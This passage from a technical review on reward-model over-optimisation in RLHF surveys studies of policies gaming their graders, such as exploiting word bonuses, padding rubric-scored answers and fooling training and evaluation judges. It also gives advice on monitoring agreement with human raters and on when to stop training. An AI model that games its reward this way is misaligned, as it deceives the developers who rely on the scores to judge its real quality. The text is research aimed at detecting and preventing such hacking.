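They predicted from the same formulas that refreshing the proxy k times over the same distance would add β × d × log k to the final gold reward. Going from one round to four would add 1.39 × β × d, and going from four to eight would add another 0.69 × β × d. In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested repeated refreshing with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of people. The gains leveled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimization remained after four. The best results came from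 training each new reward model on all the comparisons collected so far and restarting the policy from the original model. Policies that continued from an over-optimized version often failed to recover, much as Ye and Benton found.

How far a developer can train also depends on how much data the proxy was trained on. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) find that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the allowed KL divergence. If data is the limiting factor, going from 1,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 35%. A frozen cosine reward was not trained on comparisons of the policy's outputs, so neither this law nor the 2022 formulas can predict when to stop training on it.

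### One grader in training, three in evaluation

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, using either GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the grader. For each medical or science question, the grader marked every criterion in a rubric as met or not met, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, which were not used in training, then graded the policy's answers as a panel.

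Every 25 steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the training grader had newly marked as met since the last checkpoint. They calculated what share of these, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Training grader and subject | Agreement with the panel before training | New credits rejected by the whole panel |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medical | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
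| GPT-4o-mini, science | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medical | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The policy trained with GPT-4o-mini on medical questions also got worse on HealthBench, a separate benchmark with criteria written by physicians. Its HealthBench score peaked at step 200, and by step 450 it had lost a quarter of its gain. GPT-4o-mini's scores kept rising until the end of training or close to it, so the reward did not indicate when to stop training.

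Agreement with the panel before training identified the better grader, but a comparison with human labels would have been less clear. On a separate set of medical answers that experts had marked criterion by criterion, GPT-4o-mini scored 76.3 and GPT-OSS-120B 80.2 on macro-F1, which averages accuracy on passes and fails. The three panel members scored between 79.7 and 80.9. The two graders were only about four points apart, although GPT-4o-mini's errors grew steadily during training and GPT-OSS-120B's did not.

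Even the better grader did not ensure better answers. On medical questions, the panel of three models preferred the trained model for 85.8% of prompts when it applied the rubrics, but preferred the starting model for 78.4% when it judged overall quality without them. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for containing something, and very little penalized errors or padding. Raters who check a policy during training should therefore judge overall quality, not how well an answer covers the reference.

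Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same divergence when they graded outputs every 20 steps with both the training judge and a stronger one. On medical questions, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%. They note that a constant bias in either judge would shift its curve up or down but could not make one curve fall while the other rises. A developer can therefore compare the trends of the cosine and the human ratings even though their scales differ.

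It is hard to predict when over-optimization will begin. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) gave a grader one known bias at a time, such as a bonus for certain words. The policy learned to exploit the bias in six of eight runs, starting between step 68 and step 478. Exploitation of the word bonus began at step 116 in an instruction-following task but at step 460 in a medical one. Exploitation tended to begin sooner when outputs with the favored feature were already more likely to be good early in training. A developer who stopped checking after step 300 would have missed three of the six cases.

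### With a frozen embedding model

The derivation applies unchanged to a cosine reward, because it depends only on the advantages and not on how the proxy produces its scores. Measuring the correlation is also slightly simpler, because a developer needs to compute each cosine only once, whereas Ye and Benton had to average three to six gradings of each output to reduce the proxy's noise.

If agreement falls during training while the embedding model and references stay fixed, either the policy's outputs or the raters' standards have changed. To check the raters, the developer can mix outputs from earlier checkpoints into each rating batch without identifying them. If these outputs get lower ratings than before, the raters have become stricter.

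These checks still require people, even though a strong language model would be cheaper. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic rewards, describes training runs in which the policy's outputs fooled both the training judge and the evaluation judge. The training code can detect some warning signs without a judge by recording the length and language of every output and counting how often the same text appears for different prompts. These measurements would have caught the runaway stories and BLEURT's hotel review.

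Updating the proxy is harder, because the usual cosine reward has no grading instructions that a developer could rewrite in minutes, as they could with a language model. Changing how an embedding model scores texts means retraining it, replacing it, or fitting a small network to its vectors, as Böhm and colleagues did for news summaries. The developer can test a candidate encoder immediately on all the outputs that people have already rated, checking whether its within-prompt correlation with those ratings is higher than the current encoder's, especially on the most recent outputs.

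Ye and Benton's results suggest caution about retraining on ratings. For stories, fine-tuning the proxy on a small number of samples reduced its agreement with the expert, and clearly improving it took thousands. Human ratings of outputs are usually just numbers, and the proxy that learned from numbers alone was the one that failed within 200 steps. An embedding model may behave differently, but the developer should keep checking agreement as often after retraining as before. Restarting the policy from the original model is also safer than continuing from one that has already over-optimized.

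The developer can also change the reward without touching the embedding model, by using better references or by adding a penalty for a specific fault, as Wieting and colleagues did for length. Yang and colleagues tested a remedy that could be adapted here. They randomly left out 30% or 50% of each rubric's criteria at every step, using the same selection for all outputs in a group, so that a policy could not rely on any one criterion. For an 8-billion-parameter model on science questions, the drop from the peak shrank from 21.5 points to 18.0 or 16.4. With a cosine reward, the developer could collect several references per prompt and pick one at random for each group. This might make it harder to exploit the wording of a single reference, but it would not help with errors that the encoder makes for every reference, such as ignoring a changed number.

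If no repair works, the developer can stop training and keep the checkpoint with the highest average rating. Ye and Benton did much the same and got 8% and 39% of the possible gain from the original proxy. Ten checks of 100 outputs each would cover 500 training steps and require 1,000 rated outputs, about as many as one precise measurement of the correlation requires. The highest of ten noisy averages will be partly due to luck, so the developer should estimate the final gain from new ratings of that checkpoint and the starting model.
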